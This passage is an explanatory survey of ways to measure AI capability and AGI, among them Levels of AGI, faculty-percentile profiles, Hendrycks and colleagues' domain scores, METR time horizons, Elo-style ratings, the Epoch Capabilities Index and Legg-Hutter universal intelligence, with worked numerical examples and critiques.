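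A general system is rated at a level if it performs at that level on most tasks. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so the authors rated them Emerging overall. The authors didn't set an exact share of tasks. They expect a test to require a very high share, but probably less than 100%, because people are generally intelligent even though each person is better at some tasks than others. A system that was Competent at 60% of tasks would be Competent at most of them but would probably still fail the test.

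DeepMind also places other definitions of AGI on its scale. It puts Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the models of 2023 were already AGI at Emerging, Legg's definition at Competent, and the threshold in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. In placing the charter there, DeepMind takes "humans" to mean outstanding workers, which the charter does not specify.

### A percentile for each of ten faculties

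*Levels of AGI* did not include a test. In 2026 Burnell and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier paper, proposed a way to build one based on ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic faculties.

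Testers would give a system a broad set of tasks for each of ten faculties. They would keep the tasks private so that no system could learn the answers in training, and an independent body would audit both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's percentile among these people in each faculty would then form a cognitive profile, used in place of a single total score.

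The sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because many of the abilities that matter in real situations develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling. Levels of AGI instead compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill. A gardener who left school at 18 would belong in the sample for every faculty, but not in the Levels of AGI comparison group for contract drafting. A system at the 99th percentile of this sample for problem solving could still be a mediocre engineer compared with human engineers.

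Burnell and colleagues published three example profiles, all for hypothetical systems. They could not have completed one for a real system, because several faculties lacked good tests. According to the Japanese news article *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* ("How can AGI be achieved?", @IT, 2026), DeepMind held a contest in March and April 2026 to collect tests for five of the ten faculties (learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition).

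In their view, a system that falls below the median on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and would probably struggle in some real-world settings, even if it is at the 99th percentile on the other nine. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings.

Beating the median on all ten faculties is harder than being an average person, because an average person is below the median on at least one. The share of people above the median on all ten would be one in 1,024 (2¹⁰) if the faculties were unrelated, and half if they were perfectly related. The true share is between these, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

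For the same reason, such a system would outperform half the sample on each faculty, but a different half each time. Someone with a poor memory and excellent judgment of other people might do worse than the system on memory but better on social cognition. The share of people it outperforms on every faculty might therefore be far less than half.

Plenty of people reach the 99th percentile on one faculty, but a person who reached it on all ten would be extremely rare. The share of people who do so could be at most one in 100, if the faculties were perfectly correlated, and would be one in 10²⁰ if they were independent.

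Even this profile would need further scrutiny before anyone concluded that a system matched the full range of human ability. The sample lacks exceptional people, and the scores themselves would be uncertain. A poorly worded prompt can lower a score, a test of one faculty may accidentally measure another, and a model may give very different answers when it attempts the same task twice. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, if a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

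A profile can also hide weaknesses within a faculty. Perception includes sight and hearing, so if testers averaged the results, excellent hearing could conceal poor sight. Burnell and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated statistics might give more informative scores. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much a weakness in each faculty affects real work, and they recommend testing a system on the actual job before relying on it.

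### A total score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together. They derive ten domains from the theory and adapt tests designed for people to score an AI in each. They then combine the scores into a single total, with each domain weighted 10%.

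| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and using information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
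| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total of 57% is the share of available points it earned. It isn't a percentile, so it doesn't show how many people GPT-5 outperforms, and it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 57% as intelligent as a person. Each domain is capped at 10 points, so GPT-5 gets full marks for reading and writing whether it is slightly or vastly better than a well-educated adult.

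Ten of the 30 points separating GPT-5 from GPT-4 come from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examines where GPT-5 still lost points. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the paper that scored the two models. Weak vision affected more than the visual score. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text rather than images, so weak vision probably explains much of what looked like poor reasoning. It also lowered the score for working memory, which includes remembering layouts and long videos.

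In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for these two models only. The 57% is therefore for a model released in August 2025, and later models have probably improved on it. Todd guessed in early 2026 that software for working as an agent would improve GPT-5.4's scores, especially on memory, but doubted that the model would reach 100% in every domain. Models have since become much better at solving unfamiliar puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's own supporting software, needed about half as many actions as human solvers on the ARC-AGI-3 test.

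Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to prioritize breadth, but critics have questioned this choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a zero for long-term memory storage lowers a system's score no more than a zero for speed. He regards the two failures as very different because a system that can't retain anything new lacks a component of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the underlying theory, which psychologists developed for people, from the weights and adapted tests that researchers later chose for AI. Even strong evidence for the theory does not show that those choices are sound.

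How abilities are divided into domains also affects their weights. Long-term memory counts for 20% of the total because it appears as two domains. The same answers from GPT-5 would have scored 61% if the researchers had treated long-term memory as one domain and weighted the resulting nine domains equally. They would have scored 47% if the researchers had instead merged general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into one domain of acquired knowledge.

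However, the weights cannot change whether a system counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100%, and because no domain can exceed full marks, a weighted average reaches 100% only when every domain does. The weights do affect how far away AGI appears to be and whether a system meets a lower threshold. Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model could pass 95% with perfect scores in nine domains and just over half marks for long-term memory storage.

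### Averages, minimums and jagged systems

A system can pass if its scores are averaged but fail if only its weakest score counts, because an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. In the following invented example, 100 is the level of a well-educated adult and the pass mark is 70.

| | Jagged system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 100 | 72 |
| Mathematics | 100 | 75 |
| Reasoning | 95 | 74 |
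| Vision | 90 | 70 |
| Long-term memory | 15 | 74 |
| **Average** | **80: pass** | **73: pass** |
| **Geometric mean** | **66: fail** | **73: pass** |
| **Minimum** | **15: fail** | **70: pass** |

The jagged system has a higher average but a much lower minimum. The geometric mean, here the fifth root of the product of the five scores, falls between these two rules because it penalizes a very low score more than an average does but still gives some credit for high ones. A fourth rule counts the abilities that reach the pass mark, as Levels of AGI does with tasks. The jagged system reaches it on four out of five, which would satisfy "most" but not a requirement of 90%.

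Which rule is appropriate depends on how the work combines the abilities. The jagged system is the better choice for translating a one-page letter, because the task hardly needs long-term memory. However, it would manage a six-week house renovation badly. It could read the plans and check the builder's arithmetic, but its excellent mathematics would not make up for forgetting within a day that the plumber had cancelled. Khoja and Hiscott similarly write that a full system is arguably only as capable as its weakest link, although the score they discuss is an average.

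Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these rules as settings of one formula. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalized mean is

((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls without limit, it approaches the minimum. Fourati applied it to an earlier draft of the GPT-5 scores, which averaged 58%. The result fell to 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0, and about zero at *p* = −0.5. Fourati recommends averaging the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

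The 24% should not be taken too literally. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing a zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on how tiny that number is. A floor of one-millionth of full marks gives the reported geometric mean of 16%, while a floor of one-thousandth would give 31% and also raise the recommended measure. A memory test probably could not distinguish between those two floors. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. This is weak support, because the benchmark's designers could have changed those scores by making the puzzles easier or harder.

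The measure does show how much a weak domain can matter. Fourati simulated a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scored 30% instead of zero for long-term memory storage. Its average would rise by only three points, to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

A strict minimum also has a problem, because some intelligent people would fail it. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, and later earned a university degree and wrote several books. Under a minimum rule that included vision, she would have scored zero. Averaging the ten domains would have lowered her score by about 20 points for sight and hearing alone. Her general intelligence is not in doubt, so either rule can understate the intelligence of someone who lacks a sense. In a note on perception, Burnell and colleagues allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

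### Scales that rate the task

An AI's ability can also be measured by the difficulty of the tasks it can do. ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates the demands of each test question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. The levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model assigns them using a written description of each level. The researchers then test an AI on thousands of rated questions and measure how its success rate falls as the demand rises.

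An AI's ability on a scale is defined as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. If a model answered 95% of level 2 reasoning questions correctly, 70% at level 3 and 30% at level 4, its reasoning ability would be about 3.5. Time horizons use the same approach, but rate tasks by how long they take people. Ability scores also help predict whether a model will succeed at a question it hasn't seen, because researchers can compare the question's demands with the model's abilities. A percentile doesn't allow this comparison, because it contains no information about what the tasks required.

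The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses a simpler version in its AI capability indicators. They rate AI in nine areas, including language, vision and social interaction, each on a five-level scale from rudimentary ability to the full human range. Language alone has thousands of tests, so the reviewers sampled about half of the roughly 40 types of task, such as translation and answering questions, and judged which level matched AI's performance on the main benchmarks. The OECD warns that a test may correspond to a different level when researchers make it harder as AI improves.

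Scales of demand still rely on human judgment, because somebody has to describe what makes one task more demanding than another. They also don't show how many people could do a level 4 task, so researchers would have to give people the same rated questions to place an AI among humans. But the scale does not depend on who took the test, and an open-ended scale such as ADeLe's can continue past what the best test-taker can do, while the OECD's scale cannot because its top level is human ability.

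### When a system beats the whole sample

Testing even a large sample of people gives little information about the very top of human ability. Suppose that 100 million adults meet the educational requirement and researchers test 1,000 of them at random. On average, about 100,000 adults would outperform the best person in the sample, but the number depends on whether the researchers happened to pick someone exceptional. In 95% of such samples, it would be between about 2,500 and 370,000.

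The 99th percentile is a more stable benchmark. In the same example, between about 480,000 and 1.7 million adults would outperform the tenth-best person in the sample, a range of less than fourfold. This helps explain why Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's maximum. They acknowledge that matching the best score would be a somewhat stronger test, but say that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

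Testing more people would raise the ceiling but not remove it. Suppose everyone alive attempts 60 problems and the best person solves 41. A system that solves 42 and a system that solves all 60 would both outperform 100% of humans. Levels of AGI has the same limit at Level 5, where a chess program that narrowly beats the world champion gets the same rating as another program that never loses to the first.

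Percentiles are even less informative about abilities that people don't have. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might be able to communicate with animals by analyzing their calls and brain signals. If every human scores zero on a test of that ability, a system that understands one call from one species gets the same top percentile as one that can hold a long conversation with a whale. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure how much each system understood.

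## Scales that continue above the best human

A scale that continues above the best human needs a unit other than the number of people a system outperforms. Researchers have tried human working time, the gap between ordinary and outstanding professionals, the odds of success, and the reward a system could collect across every environment that a computer can simulate.

### Working time and group size

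The AI researcher Richard Ngo treats AGI as a matter of degree in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. The AI has no time limit of its own. The tasks become more demanding as *t* increases:

| Time the experts have | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognizing objects in a picture, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
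| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short passage, looking up a fact |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, writing a short article |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, becoming proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo compares AI with experts because most laypeople have little experience with most tasks. He expects AI to master short tasks first, since even people find it hard to stay coherent over long ones. He judged the systems of 2023 to be 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. The nonprofit METR has used a working definition of AGI that would fall near the bottom of the table. Under it, an AGI can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including "complex, months-long projects".

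Ngo's scale extends beyond a single expert by adding people. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans who work together on a task for time *t*. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity cooperating for a year.

Time and headcount both have a true zero, but they don't combine into one number. A thousand people working for an hour and one person working for a thousand hours both put in 1,000 hours. The group could translate a leaflet into 200 languages, which no single translator could do in 1,000 hours, but it couldn't write a decent novel in an hour, as one person could in a thousand. An AI might therefore outdo one but not the other. The largest groups also have no baseline. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, and nobody knows what 20,000 times as many could achieve in a year if they all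 cooperated.

Readers of Ngo's post also objected that an expert's one-second answer draws on years of learning. The physicist Edward Witten could instantly answer questions about string theory that no AI of 2023 could answer. Ngo replied that the learning is itself a long task. An AI that can spend a month doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor is a 1-month AGI, and he considers it unfair to test it only on the questions that one specialist happens to have studied. Another reader pointed out that becoming a surgeon takes people much longer than a year, so a 1-year AGI might still be unable to learn a profession that did not exist when it was trained. Ngo thinks people can almost always split longer projects into parts, but it is less clear how anyone would split up learning to be a surgeon.

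### METR's time horizon

Ngo did not propose a test, but Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced one for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Their 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts by timing people. The current public version of the test has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks each result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one programmer finishes in 20 minutes and another in 80, the length is 40 minutes, the square root of 20 × 80.

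An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its formula as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*. A higher *α* means a more capable AI, and a higher *β* means that its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* is 4, *β* is 0.8 and time is in minutes. The 50% time horizon is then 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The same AI has an 80% chance on tasks of about 10 minutes and a 33% chance on tasks of an hour.

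The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work on its own. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. An AI also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its time horizon. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the same kind of work doesn't make a task longer, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

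The time horizon has grown very quickly. Most of the estimates below are from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
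| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling every seven months since 2019. The recent pace is closer to four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the seven-month pace and 8-fold at the four-month pace.

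The finding that AI's time horizon doubles every few months is more reliable than any single estimate of that horizon, such as 12 hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR could not get valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate.

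The same proportional increase in task length may also add different amounts of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So although human time is a ratio scale for the length of a job, it may not be even an interval scale for the ability the job requires.

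Critics also object to the success rate and to the tasks. Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar when unreliability is the main problem with these systems. The 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was only about 4 hours. METR replies that measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that the 50% and 80% time horizons have followed similar trends. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. A biased sample would affect the level of every time horizon, but it would affect the trend only if the bias differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that it could differ because stronger programmers may have attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check.

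### When the tasks get very long

To locate an AI's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the AI can do and others that it can't. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that AIs couldn't do. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its 50% point might have been slightly higher than its predecessor's or about ten times as high. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

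Adding longer tasks is expensive because several professionals have to spend weeks on each one to establish how long it takes. METR has published no firm figure for some newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Todd indirectly estimated 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available, by converting Anthropic's internal capability index into time horizons.

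*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from a new version of the test, which METR released in November 2026. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set, but their lengths are estimates. Other new tasks call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models do very well on long programming tasks, so a single time horizon would hide how uneven their abilities are.

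Time horizons are much shorter on real work than on the test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The task length at which they succeeded half the time was therefore at most a few hours, while METR had put a model from the spring at 16 hours or more. The gap is wider at 80% success, where Naam puts the time horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and 9 minutes for Google's.

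Part of the gap comes from the people being compared. METR's professionals see each task for the first time, as a new contractor would, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code and might need one hour for a task that takes a contractor eight. The rest probably comes from the tasks, since few requests at work are as fully specified and easy to check as a test question.

An AI can also have a long time horizon without being superhuman. METR can time a 16-hour task only because somebody finished it, so an AI that completes half of such tasks is doing what a competent programmer could do in two working days. The scale goes above what one person can do when tasks take longer than a career, and Ngo's larger groups extend it further. But a task nobody has ever completed has no human completion time, only a minimum equal to the effort people have already spent on it.

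### The gap between professionals as a unit

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, defines a superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This gap can be measured in the quality of work as well as its speed. The group also has a lower level for AI that at least matches the top human experts at these tasks. For AI research alone, it defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over the best researcher at an AI company is twice that person's lead over the company's median researcher.

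This is more specific than "vastly better than humans", and it adapts to each field. But a gap has a size only on a particular scale, and the definition does not name one. Suppose the median programmer finishes one feature a week and the best programmer finishes eight. There are two natural ways to double the gap:

- On a linear scale, the best programmer is 7 features ahead. Twice that is 14, so a superintelligence finishes 8 + 14 = 22 features a week.
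- On a logarithmic scale, equal steps are equal multiples, and the best programmer is 8 times as productive as the median. Two more steps of that size multiply the best programmer's output by 8 × 8 = 64, so a superintelligence finishes 8 × 64 = 512 features a week.

If the median is *m* and the best is *b*, the target is 3*b* − 2*m* on a linear scale and *b*³/*m*² on a logarithmic one. If the best programmer does eight times as much as the median one, the definition fits both an AI that does slightly less than three of the best programmers (the linear target) and one that does as much as 64 of them (the logarithmic target).

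A linear scale can set an impossible target on tasks that have a maximum score. If the median radiologist reads 96% of scans correctly and the best reads 99%, a superintelligence would have to read 105% correctly. Using the logarithm of the odds avoids this. The median radiologist gets 24 scans right for each one wrong, and the best gets 99 right, or 4.125 times as many. Multiplying by 4.125 twice more gives about 1,685 right for each one wrong, or 99.94%, so the superintelligence would make about one mistake for every 17 the best radiologist makes.

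Uncertainty about the best human also makes the target uncertain. If a better programmer is found who finishes ten features a week, the linear target rises from 22 to 28 and the logarithmic one from 512 to 1,000. Replacing the median professional with the median adult would also raise the targets, because most adults can't program at all. The logarithmic target would become infinite, since the best programmer is infinitely many times as productive as someone who finishes nothing.

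### Elo ratings

Chess has a scale on which differences have a definite meaning at every level. The physicist Arpad Elo designed it to rate players from their results against each other. If player A has rating *R*ₐ and player B has rating *R*ᵦ, A's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, which is odds of 10 to 1.

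After each game, a player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score, and *K* sets how fast ratings change. With *K* = 20, a player with an expected score of 0.76 gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. Ratings level off when players score about as well as the formula predicts.

The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so a 200-point lead predicts the same result between two beginners as between two grandmasters. It also means the scale has no true zero, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400.

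This allows ratings to continue above the best human without any person having to win games up there. The best players are rated around 2,850, and lists of chess programs put the strongest at about 3,600. A lead of 750 points means that a human champion would score about 1.3 points in 100 games. Such a small number is hard to measure directly, but programs of intermediate strength can link the two. (The lists of programs come almost entirely from games between programs, so the two sets of ratings are only roughly comparable.)

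Linking players in this way assumes that the odds multiply. If A scores 3 points for each of B's, and B scores 3 for each of C's, A should score 9 for each of C's. Real players can break this rule, for example when C's style troubles A, so predictions must be checked against games. Chess also has a ceiling. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect programs will draw almost every game and have nearly equal ratings, even if one can calculate much further ahead.

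Chess Elo ratings show how much the AI Futures Project's choice of scale matters. If the median professional is rated 2,500 and the best player 2,850, adding twice the 350-point gap to the best player's rating puts a chess superintelligence at 3,550, which the strongest programs have passed. Someone could instead measure ability by the odds against the median professional, which are 1 to 1 for that professional and about 7.5 to 1 for the best player. Applied linearly to these odds, the same rule gives a target of 20.5 to 1, or a rating of only about 3,025, so a program rated 3,200 would be superintelligent at chess on the odds scale but not on the Elo scale.

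There is a reasonable argument for using the ratings themselves. If a player gains 50 points by solving puzzles and another 50 by studying openings, it seems natural to say that doing both brought twice the improvement of either one alone. On the scale of odds, the second gain would count as larger merely because it came later. But this argument is about which way of describing improvement is more useful, and chess results can't settle that.

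### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI models rarely play games against each other, but they do take many of the same tests. The research group Epoch AI uses these results to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles Elo's, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

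1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models from 2023 and 2026 can share a scale even if they have no useful test in common, because models released in between took both the older, easier tests and the newer, harder ones. The index has no upper limit as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks.

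Epoch AI reported in its November 11, 2026 newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with the new record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 5-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

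On Epoch AI's scale, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 and GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so the 5-point difference between the newer models is a quarter of the distance between the older two. A 3% higher score doesn't mean Claude Fable 5.2 is 3% more capable, because the percentage depends on the scores Epoch AI chose. If it had chosen 30 and 50, the newer models would score 74 and 69, still 5 points apart, but the lead would be 7%.

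Ratios of differences also stay the same when a scale's zero or unit changes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that means 19 points in a year instead of 10, moving the zero leaves both gains unchanged, and changing the size of a point multiplies both by the same number. The ratio compares rates of improvement on this index, so it doesn't mean that the models became 1.9 times as intelligent.

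All this assumes that a point means the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has this property, because each one measures something related to capability rather than capability itself. Similarly, a ruler made of unevenly stretched rubber would put objects in the right order, but a marked centimetre would be longer in some places than in others. On Lewis's view, a chart of AI scores therefore can't show whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down.

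The choice of benchmarks gives this objection some force. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three metrics, but notes that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A collection with more tests of judgment might have shown a smaller gain. The fitted model makes testable predictions, such as a new AI system's score on a benchmark it has not yet taken, so a point on the index has some meaning. But good predictions don't show whether a point corresponds to a fixed amount of general ability.

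The index also lacks a human reference point. It is based on the scores of AI models, so a reader cannot tell from a score of 174 whether a model is above or below the best human, or by how much. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off of combining many benchmarks, whereas METR's units are easy to interpret but cover fewer kinds of work. The two scales can be linked approximately by a rule of thumb, cited by Naam, that each 5-point increase on the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. The rule comes from models that METR has measured, and extending it to stronger ones assumes that the relationship stays the same.

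In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another scale with no human landmark: perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words or word fragments. A perfect predictor would score 1, so unlike the ECI this scale has a fixed end point that nobody chose. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but notes that perplexity captures only the first stage of training and depends on how a model splits text into pieces. Perplexity misses most of what changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between the two models, while METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to nearly 6 hours.

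### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a scale in 2007 that needs neither people nor a chosen set of benchmarks. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula for the agent's universal intelligence:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

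The symbols have the following meanings:

- *π* is the agent, described by what it does after any possible history of observations and rewards.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
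- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long counts twice as much as one that needs 11 bits, and about a thousand times as much as one that needs 20. Without such weights, the sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite. The weights also reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, because an agent does well if it tries simple hypotheses about its surroundings first.

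Universal intelligence is a ratio scale if the way of writing programs is fixed. An agent scores zero if it would earn no reward in any environment, and one agent can have twice the universal intelligence of another. The scale extends far above humans, up to the score of the best possible agent, but nobody can calculate a score on it.

The obstacle is *K*, which no program can compute in general. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any environment. Someone could then write a second program that goes through all environments in order, stops at the first with a complexity above a million bits, and simulates it. The second program would be perhaps a few thousand bits long, including the part that computes *K*. But an environment that complex has no program shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Finding a short program for an environment gives an upper limit on its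 complexity, but there is no general way to be sure that a shorter one doesn't exist.

Even if *K* were known, the scores would depend on the reference machine, which is the computer or programming language used to measure program length. The same environment may need a long program in one language and a short one in another that has the right command built in. Here is an invented case with two environments and two agents:

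| | Guessing game | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program on machine 1 | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Shortest program on machine 2 | 5 bits | 3 bits |
| Ann's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Ben's expected reward | 0.5 | 1.0 |

On machine 1, the guessing game has a weight of 1/8 and the maze 1/32. Ann scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119, and Ben scores 0.5/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.094. On machine 2, the weights are swapped, so Ann scores 0.053 and Ben 0.141. Ben now ranks as more intelligent than Ann, although neither agent has changed.

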